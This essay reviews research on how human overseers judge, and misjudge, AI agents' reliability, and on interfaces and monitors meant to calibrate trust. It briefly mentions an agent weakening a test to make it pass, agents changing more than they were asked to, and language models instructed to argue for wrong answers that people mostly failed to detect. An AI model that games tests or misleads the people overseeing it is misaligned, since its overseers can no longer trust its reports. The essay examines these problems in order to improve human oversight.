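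*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested whether people could predict an AI's choices, which is closer to asking about its aims. In January 2025, 300 people made nine economic decisions, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when acting for a user. They earned a bonus for each accurate prediction. The researchers compared the predictions with the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

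| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

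People also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Those who gave away more tokens predicted that it would be more generous, even in a version of the task they had not faced themselves. People with more experience of AI predicted no better. A developer who would never weaken a test to make it pass might likewise assume, without evidence, that an agent wouldn't either.

GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and newer models may choose differently. He and colleagues accept that future models could come closer to people's average expectations, but they think people will keep projecting their own preferences, because this tendency did not depend on what the AI chose.

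People also seem to expect too little variation in an AI's abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI can be very good on average yet hard to use well, because people can't tell where it will fail. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) adds that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. An interface's prediction tests should therefore include some jobs that look easy, particularly jobs similar to ones the agent has done well.

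### Predicting what an overseer will expect

Asking for a forecast before every job would soon become tiresome. An interface might instead learn from many people's answers and predict what a particular overseer expects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, provide the basis for this idea. They studied what they call the human generalisation function, which describes how people use one of an AI's answers to judge how it will do on other questions:

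*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

This is the probability a person assigns to the AI *f* answering question *x* correctly, once they have seen its answer to another question, *x*′.

Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question, *x*, correctly. They then saw an answer to another question, *x*′, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers chose more pairs that were likely to produce one.

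They then trained several programs to predict whether people would revise their estimates. The best was BERT, a small language model from 2018. It would rank a pair of questions that had changed people's estimates above a pair that hadn't about 81% of the time. A program given only whether the answer to *x*′ was right would do so 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% and 32% on average).

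If people generalise wrongly, a more capable AI can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second AI solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, it will get a third of the problems wrong. The first AI will make no mistakes if its user gives it only arithmetic.

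The researchers looked for this effect by comparing eight language models' answers with the expectations BERT predicted. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a person would use an AI they thought at least 50% likely to be right. When the person required 99%, so that wrong answers counted far more heavily, GPT-4 came last, but by a tiny margin. It scored 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other seven scored 0.381 to 0.392. The result also depends on BERT's predictions, because nobody asked people what they expected of these particular models.

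An oversight interface could compare such predictions with an agent's test record. Suppose a developer has just watched an agent repair a difficult scheduling fault, and the agent's next job is a small change to database code. The predictor estimates that most developers would now expect a 95% chance of success, but the agent succeeds at only 70% of similar jobs in tests. The interface could flag the job before the developer approves it.

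Vafa and colleagues modelled people in general, so a flag would show what a typical developer expects, which may differ from what this developer expects. The interface could ask the developer for a forecast only on flagged jobs, to check whether they share the typical expectation. The flagging model would also need new training data, because the original questions each had one correct answer, unlike most of an agent's work, and participants saw only one earlier answer at a time. People's expectations have also probably changed since 2024.

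### Can people say what they expect?

People often overrate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in writing how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

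This is a good reason not to rely on an overseer's claim to understand an agent. Self-ratings can also miss improvement, as when people learned to control Tian and colleagues' robot arm without reporting that they understood it better. Forecasts are less vulnerable to these errors because people don't have to explain the agent or judge their own understanding. People can still be overconfident in their forecasts, but comparing the forecasts with the agent's record will show this.

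Another objection is that asking a question may change the belief or behaviour it is meant to measure. Asking Rozenblit and Keil's participants for an explanation changed their view of themselves. A developer who has to forecast how many reports will be right may start to wonder about them and rerun tests they would otherwise have skipped. That could make the work safer, but the interface would collect less evidence of how the developer behaves when nobody asks.

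The interface could measure this effect by asking for a forecast before a random half of approvals. If the developer reruns the tests 50% of the time after a question and 20% otherwise, the question is also acting as a reminder. Equal rates would suggest that the question has little immediate effect, although it could still change the developer's habits gradually. People do not always revise their answers when asked twice, since most of the random pairs in Vafa and colleagues' survey produced no change.

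A deeper objection is that an overseer may not have one stable model of the AI to report. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. They found that users alternate between treating a language model as a tool and as something like a person, depending on the risk they are trying to manage. The developer might call the agent a tool when checking its code and a colleague when excusing its mistakes.

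Such framings can affect decisions. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give maths problems to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was better at one set of problems and worse at the other. When the AI had a name and answered in a human-like way, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

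Developers can forecast how many of the agent's reports will be right whether they think of it as a tool or a colleague. If the forecast depends on that framing, a single questionnaire answer could be misleading. The interface should therefore ask during the work itself, in the same words each time, and keep separate records for different kinds of job. If a developer says 70% while reviewing database code and 95% while approving a routine change, both answers are useful, but their average wouldn't show what the developer expects in either situation.

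## Monitors that infer mistaken beliefs from reliance

Forecast questions take up an overseer's time and may change how they work. A monitor is meant to avoid both problems by using decisions the overseer makes anyway, such as which reports to approve without checking. It estimates from these decisions how reliable the overseer thinks the AI is, compares this with the AI's measured reliability, and acts when the gap exceeds a threshold.

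Suppose a developer always reruns tests that take two minutes but never those that take ten. If they expect to lose 50 minutes to a missed fault, they must put the chance of a false report between 4% and 20%, which means they think 80% to 96% of the agent's reports are right. The measured figure is 70%, so they overestimate the agent's accuracy by at least 10 points, and a monitor with a 5-point threshold would raise an alarm. But if they expect to lose only 20 minutes to a missed fault, the same behaviour fits any belief between 50% and 90%, including the correct one.

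### Comparing the AI with the person's own ability

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, looked at whether people give a task to an AI or do it themselves. Their method uses four probabilities:

- *P*_auto is the chance that the AI does the task correctly.
- *P*_trust is the person's estimate of *P*_auto.
- *P*_man is the chance that the person does the task correctly by hand.
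- *P̂*_man is the person's estimate of *P*_man.

A person over-trusts the AI, on this definition, when both of these trust equations hold:

*P*_trust > *P̂*_man and *P*_man > *P*_auto

In words, the person thinks the AI is better at the task than they are, but it is worse. Reversing both inequalities gives under-trust. A program can't observe what the person thinks, so it infers *P*_trust > *P̂*_man from the person's decision to delegate. The comparison between *P*_man and *P*_auto has to come from performance data.

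Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints, then a storm cut its accuracy to 50%. The instructions gave 75% as the average success rate for manual inspection, and an indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability. During the storm, the program warned participants who delegated an inspection if they had also delegated at least one of the previous two.

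Of the 194 participants, Okamura and Yamada analysed the 116 who reached at least 15 checkpoints in time. Those who received no warnings did 15% of inspections by hand before the storm and 22% during it, not a significant change. Among those who saw the written warning "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. A warning sign, a sound and a cartoon drone had smaller effects. People who saw the written warning were also significantly better at telling damaged from undamaged road. They were right in 72% of inspections, compared with 60% for those without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the groups.

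The written warning came close to telling people which button to press, so some may have obeyed it without changing their view of the drone. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021), a preliminary study, makes this more plausible. Players in an online game decided each round whether to accept a robot's search results, and messages from the robot moved some players away from the choice its record supported. One robot had gained points in every round, but after it displayed a message predicting that it would do badly in the next, the number of players accepting its results fell from 23 to 13. Another had lost points in every round, and the number accepting its results rose from 10 to 18 after it displayed an apology and a promise to improve.

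The trust equations can also hold when a person has an accurate model of the AI. Suppose a developer correctly believes that an agent gets database code right 50% of the time. The developer would get it right 75% of the time without the agent but guesses 40%, so they delegate. The monitor reports over-trust, although the developer's mistake is about their own ability. If the developer's true success rate were 40%, delegating would be the better choice, and the monitor would report nothing even if the developer believed the agent was right 95% of the time. That false belief could still lead them to skip a check later.

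People delegate for other reasons too, such as freeing up time for another job. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *P*_man by a number *γ*, which is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task by hand. With *γ* at 0.6, the figure for a person who is right 75% of the time drops to 45%. That is below the drone's 50% in the storm, so the program would not warn them. They did not test this adjustment, and anyone using it would have to measure *γ* for each kind of situation.

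The equations also detect over-trust only after someone has acted on it. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, built a statistical model from the drone data to predict over-trust one checkpoint ahead. On that same data, the model was right 90% of the time and raised no false alarms, but it missed 28% of the cases of over-trust.

### Predicting whether a message would help

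People may stop noticing information that is always on the screen, as most of the unwarned drone pilots seem to have done. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) therefore introduces Pred-RC, a method meant to show people information about an AI's reliability only when it would improve their decisions.

Pred-RC uses a neural network that receives the person's earlier tasks and choices, the information they saw each time, and the current task. The network predicts the probability *r* that the person will give this task to the AI. It makes one prediction for showing the information and another for withholding it, and the program compares each with the AI's chance of success, *p*:

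Gap with information = |*r*_with − *p*|

Gap without information = |*r*_without − *p*|

The program shows the information if that would shrink the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's predicted chance of delegating by more than a set threshold. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would delegate with the information and a 34.9% chance without it. Showing the information would shrink the gap from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the program showed it. The participant delegated, and the AI got the task right.

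The task was to read distorted characters in 60 images, and the information shown was the AI's confidence in its reading. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on the choices of 151 people, and it predicted choices outside its training data with 81.6% accuracy. They then tested the full Pred-RC method on 52 other people. Showing the information less often worsened people's decisions about when to delegate if the moments were random, but not noticeably if Pred-RC chose them. However, participants were not randomly assigned to these two conditions, because the random condition consisted of the 151 people whose choices had trained the network.

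Pred-RC's gap is the difference between how often a person delegates and how often the AI succeeds, and these rates can differ even when the person's beliefs about the AI are accurate. Someone who reads 70% of images correctly and knows that the AI reads 85% correctly should delegate every time, which produces a 15-point gap. Pred-RC also does not account for how well the person could do the task, which Fukuchi and Yamada call an important limitation.

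In one unsuccessful case, a participant stopped delegating after watching the AI fail three times in a row. Two images later, the network still predicted about a 96% chance that they would delegate, with or without the information. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that it had learned to predict delegation for images with a blue background, which the AI usually read well, and gave too little weight to the participant's recent experience. A monitor trained on many developers could make the same mistake about one who has just seen the agent fail.

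### Keeping a running score

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a chatbot that calculates a gap after every exchange:

Δ = *H* − *M*

*H* is an estimate of the user's trust and *M* an estimate of how trustworthy the AI is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The system records over-trust if Δ is above a threshold *τ* and under-trust if Δ is below −*τ*. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

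Whether the user accepts each response has about 85% of the weight in *H*. The rest comes from the user's ratings, for example of how reliable and predictable the response was. To calculate *M*, the system divides the evidence about the AI into three parts, one that supports trusting it, one that counts against trusting it, and one that is uncertain. *M* is the supporting part plus half of the uncertain part. Each session began with 0.85 in support and 0.15 uncertain, so *M* started at 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925.

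Ding and colleagues tested CRiDiT, a prototype, on 15 people over 144 steps. A hidden researcher inserted faults into the chatbot's responses and judged how serious they were, so *M* reflected the researcher's opinion rather than a measurement of the AI.

The trial showed several ways such a score can mislead. The starting value of *M* came from the language model's result on a test of general knowledge. Participants' questionnaire answers put *H* at 0.658 on average, so the system classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had typed anything. With the chosen thresholds, 103 of the 144 steps called for a response. The legal tasks carried the most risk and so had the strictest threshold, but they triggered the lowest share of responses.

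In one session, *M* dropped to 0.492 when the researcher inserted a fault, while *H* was still 0.876. The system counted this gap of 0.384 as over-trust, although the participant had not yet seen the faulty response. After they read and rated it, *H* fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to 0.158. An oversight interface could make the same error if it detected an agent's failure before the overseer knew about it.

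A fixed warning to verify the output had almost no effect by itself, and *H* stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. When the researcher had the chatbot correct its response, the gap between *H* and *M* narrowed in all six over-trust cases, because a correction raises *M*. *H* rose in three of those cases. The gap can therefore narrow because the AI's work has improved, even when the user's belief about the AI stays the same or becomes more favourable.

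### Adapting help to the trust people report

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people directly how much they trusted an AI assistant. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI's help from 0 to 10.

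These ratings were related to whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors whose trust was high accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they had initially disagreed with it, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors whose trust was low rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

When the trust rating was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when the rating was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Each version of the experiment had 30 lay participants or 20 doctors. The supporting reasons reduced wrongful rejections at low trust by 13–31%, and the opposing reasons reduced wrongful acceptances at high trust by 10–23%. Giving reasons every time was less effective. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance.

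Most of these experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In a smaller trial with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongful acceptances when trust was high fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and wrongful rejections when trust was low fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Participants still learned the correct answer after every problem, which few overseers do.

The fixed cut-offs identify extreme trust, which is not always mistaken. A user who rates their trust at 9 out of 10 for an AI that is nearly always right would still be shown reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability.

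The researchers also tested whether a program could estimate people's trust ratings without asking them, using methods such as counting the AI's recent successes. None of the five methods did well. The best had a correlation of about 0.51 with people's ratings. On F1, which combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, no method scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. A detector would score 0.5 if both shares were half. The methods mostly used the AI's results rather than the user's choices, so a monitor that used both might do better.

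### When reliance and belief come apart

People sometimes skip checks without having a mistaken model of the AI, as the hurried developer did in the earlier example. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, one of whom knew they were accepting work without evaluating it. This user said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem", and called it a matter of discipline. A monitor would infer from this user's approvals that they thought highly of the AI.

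Conversely, Perkins and colleagues point out that frustration and distraction can look like distrust. A developer annoyed by a slow agent may write the code by hand while still believing the agent would have got it right.

Beliefs can also improve without a change in reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which giving people information about an expert system helped them judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A monitor that tracked only whether people took the advice would have missed the improvement.

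An overseer can also behave well while holding a false belief. Suppose a company requires its developers to rerun every test, and one of them wrongly thinks the agent's reports are always right. The developer follows the rule, so a monitor can't detect the mistaken belief from their behaviour. If the company drops the rule, the developer may stop checking at once.

Comparing belief with reality also requires a sound measure of the AI's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that its survey had no such measure and instead asked people whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance.

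### Where checking breaks down

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants usually checked more than they had to but still missed most of the silent defects. The researchers traced how far participants got with their checking in each of the 71 tasks.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
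| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. However, in five of the 71 tasks, participants produced output that exposed a defect but did not realise what it meant.

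One participant explained that when the tests and the compulsory check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." It would be useful for an interface to detect this mistaken belief about what the checks prove, but the clicks alone would not reveal it. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement and found the fault. Both participants had run tests, so a monitor that counted test runs would have treated them alike.

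After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants did three more, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round they aimed their checks better and were better at interpreting what the checks showed. To track how well checks are aimed, an interface could record which requirements a developer's tests have covered and point out the rest, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest. This would reveal missing evidence whatever the developer believed about the agent.

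Confidence was no better a signal than activity. Success ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed after people had seen their first results. People who often gave AI agents long tasks did no better at fixing defects than those who rarely did.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they fixed the defect. Time was also informative. Tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, though some of that time may have been spent on the repair.

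A recent failure may also change how carefully people check. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 tasks involved six people, so the difference is only suggestive. If it is real, a monitor that averages an overseer's behaviour over a week would miss changes from one task to the next.

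### Eye movements and heart rate

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses. Across all participants, people's eyes paused fewer times per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed, with about seven more pauses per minute in the successful task. Fewer pauses may therefore not indicate better oversight. The overall difference seems to reflect who tended to succeed, or which tasks they had, more than how people's eyes move when they oversee well.

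A watch recorded participants' heart activity and breathing. Neither reliably distinguished defects that participants fixed from those they missed, or tasks with faulty code from tasks with correct code. Signs of physical arousal declined over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory. The measurements covered whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone noticed a fault. On this evidence, gaze and heart rate can't show whether an overseer is checking well, let alone what the overseer believes about the agent.

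### Approvals and interruptions at work

Records from real projects show how reliance changes over much longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Among 400 reviewers, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, but 28% approved less often. Growing complacency would explain the overall trend, but so would better agents, or reviewers learning to request work that the agents do well.

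Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Blockchain News reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so the rise in sessions without individual approvals may not simply reflect growing trust.

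Counting approvals would suggest that these users' trust had grown, but counting interruptions would suggest that it had fallen. Experienced users may have switched from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may not reflect trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that the product asks for manual approval by default, so some users may be changing the setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

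Objections to an agent's work are not a clear signal either, because users can object often and still end up with insecure code. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, found that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. The rate was similar whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. Yet code written entirely by the agent introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per thousand lines as shared code (0.47 and 0.15). The projects may also have differed in other ways.

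An overseer's reason for interrupting an agent is more informative than the interruption itself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they had asked. The second reason shows where the developer expected the agent to stop. An interface could record such reasons with one optional click and compare them with the agent's permissions and usual behaviour.

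Approvals are becoming scarcer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace individual approvals by default on several of the company's plans, letting safe actions proceed and blocking risky ones. A developer who leaves this setting on may believe that the agent is reliable, may believe that the check will catch its mistakes, or may have no particular belief about either. A monitor would have no approval clicks to help it distinguish these cases.

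## Experiments on how fast people revise their beliefs about an AI

A mistaken belief about an AI does less harm if the overseer corrects it quickly. The speed of correction depends on how much their estimate changes each time they see the AI succeed or fail. The learning rates from reaching experiments don't apply to beliefs about AI, but researchers have run similar trial-by-trial experiments with AI. Some of these compare people with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule.

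### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a developer thinks an agent's reports are right 80% of the time. How far new evidence should move that estimate depends on how firmly they hold it. Suppose they hold it as firmly as if they had checked 20 reports and found 16 right. They then check ten actual reports and find five right. Together, that makes 21 right out of 30, so the estimate should fall to 70%. A developer who revises at half the Bayesian rate would lower it only to 75%.

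The same evidence should move a weaker belief further. If the 80% belief were equivalent to having seen only 4 successes and 1 failure, the ten reports would lower it to 9 out of 15, or 60%. Slow revision is therefore not necessarily a mistake. To interpret a developer's weak reaction to a false report, an interface needs information about how much evidence the developer already had.

For a single result, the ideal change is:

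change in estimate = (*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *m* is the estimate before the result, *n*₀ is the number of imagined past results, and *t* is the number of new results up to and including this one. The update rate is 1/(*n*₀ + *t*), so it shrinks as results accumulate. For the developer whose initial belief is equivalent to 20 past results, the rate is 4.8% for the first report and 3.3% for the tenth.

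Researchers can estimate *n*₀ by asking people how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The two estimates should differ by 1/(*n*₀ + 1). A developer whose belief is worth 20 results should say about 81% and 76%. One who says 84% and 64% is treating their belief as worth only four results.

### Moving about half as far

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used this method with 240 adults in the United States. Each person did ten rounds of each of three tasks with what seemed to be one AI assistant, for a total of 7,200 rounds. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied from person to person.

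In each round, participants either answered a question themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. The ratio was 0.52 for the 3,430 revisions that met the strictest rules for using people's hypothetical answers, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules.

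The benchmark relies on those hypothetical answers, so the result partly means that people moved about half as far as they had said they would. If they misjudged how they would react, the benchmark is wrong for them, and random errors in their answers would also tend to pull the figure below 1. Ten rounds are also too few to show where the estimates would have settled. People would reach the truth late if they corrected their own remaining error at half speed, but would never reach it if they always moved half as far as the ideal learner.

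Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If a person's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a second one. Some of this could be because some people give high numbers for everything. But what people had just seen did affect what they expected, since the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which depended on the random order, also predicted their first estimate in the next when the analysis left out their stated beliefs.

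Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a person who knows nothing else about an assistant could reasonably treat its skill at grammar as weak evidence of its skill at planning travel. For an overseer, the harm depends on how different the tasks are. Suppose good experience with an agent's interface code raises a developer's estimate of how often that code is right from 70% to 95%. At the measured rate of carry-over, the developer's estimate for database code would rise by 7 to 11 percentage points before they had seen the agent write any.

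Participants were more likely to let the AI answer if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in their own ability. Initial estimates of the AI's accuracy were higher among people who knew more about AI and among those who generally trusted automation more. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with an initial estimate about 8 points higher.

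### When nobody reveals the right answer

Participants in that experiment learned the correct answer every time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't. Their participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

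The first four conversations gave the model a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded whether each one switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | Switched, model right four times | Switched, model wrong four times |
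|---|---|---|---|
| First, on a question the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second, on a question the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, on a question the person had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, on a question the person had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the strongest test, because its 420 students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. Among those who talked with the model and saw the answers, 67% followed a model with a perfect record and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Among those who talked with the model but did not see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference was not statistically significant, so students who did not see the answers showed no sign of having learned which kind of model they had.

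The 67% is also a bad result. In the third experiment the model argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, regardless of its record, so these people gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. They had learned from feedback that the model had been reliable, which made them more vulnerable when it failed. An overseer who accurately estimates an agent's average reliability still needs a way to recognise the cases where it is wrong.

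People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they did not become warier of the model after resisting a false claim. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model is unreliable.

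Asking people directly about the model sometimes revealed more about their beliefs than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, people who had talked with the always-right model said that it made fewer errors, although they were no more likely to follow it. In the first experiment, 61% of people with the always-wrong model took its advice in the last conversation, even with feedback, but the same group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average in a survey afterwards. But in the third experiment, people's estimates of how often the model erred reflected its record only if they had seen the correct answers, so asking does not always make up for missing feedback.

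Participants were also poor at working out why the model was wrong. After four false answers and full feedback, they had learned about its reliability, but they thought it about as likely that the model had made honest mistakes as that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. In the planned comparison, a perfect record did not raise GPT-5's success significantly above that starting level, though a later, better-matched comparison found a rise from 74% to 90%. Trust in the model thus started high, and feedback mainly reduced it when the model performed badly.

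The conversations were short and took place in a single session, and nobody earned more for being right. The models also argued for assigned answers, unlike an agent that makes a mistake while trying to help. But the need for feedback appeared in two groups of students, both on questions they were sure of and on questions they weren't.

### Why overseers seldom get feedback

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why real users rarely learn whether an AI's advice was right. People ask about things they don't know, so they can't spot the errors. Results may come late, or depend on so many other things that nobody can trace a failure to the AI. Some questions never get a definite answer.

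A developer who approves "all tests pass" reports without rerunning the tests may count each report as a success. In the Bayesian formula, an unchecked report should not change the estimate, because it is not a result. Suppose the developer starts with an estimate of 80%, equivalent to 16 successes in 20 results, and then approves 60 unchecked reports, none of which causes a visible problem. Counting them all as successes raises the estimate to 76 out of 80, or 95%.

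The false evidence also makes the belief harder to correct. If the developer starts rerunning the tests and finds that 70% of reports are right, even an ideal learner would need 320 checked reports before their estimate fell to 75%. Someone who had given their 95% estimate only as much weight as 20 results would need 80. An interface could speed up the correction by rerunning the tests itself and showing the developer the totals. Biswas and colleagues recommend similar displays, such as a count of how many answers in the session have proved correct. People may respond differently to a summary than to results they have seen one by one, so designers would have to test whether the totals change what developers expect.

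In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Telling people the outcomes raised their trust in the AI more reliably than explaining its predictions did, but their own predictions improved only modestly. Some people revised their predictions past the AI's. Others followed the AI, found that their first guess had been better, and then often went against its advice on the next couples.

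### After a run of confident mistakes

Those reversals suggest that a bad experience can change people's behaviour quickly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how many AI mistakes it takes to change behaviour and how long the effect lasts. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was correct.

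Normally the simulated AI was right 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right. After ten such questions, some participants got five wrong answers in a row, each given with at least 70% confidence. The AI then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. People who saw these confident wrong answers bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for those who never saw any. Five right answers given with low confidence did less damage.

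The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
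| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single bad answer had no statistically significant effect on how much people bet, but three did. Bets fell further after five, but seven or nine caused no larger drop. Bets then stayed low to the end of the session, while people's judgement partly recovered. After nine bad answers, people correctly judged 72% of the AI's answers at first and 84% later, compared with 92% for people who had seen no bad answers. Those who saw nine also won less over the rest of the session, an average of 118 cents compared with 207 for those who saw none.

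Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet as a measure of trust, but people were betting on their own judgement of each answer and could win by correctly calling it wrong. A low bet may therefore show that someone no longer felt able to interpret the AI's confidence. Caution was also reasonable, because nobody had told participants that the AI's unreliable period was over. An overseer might similarly regain an accurate idea of when an agent fails and still check its work more than necessary given that knowledge.

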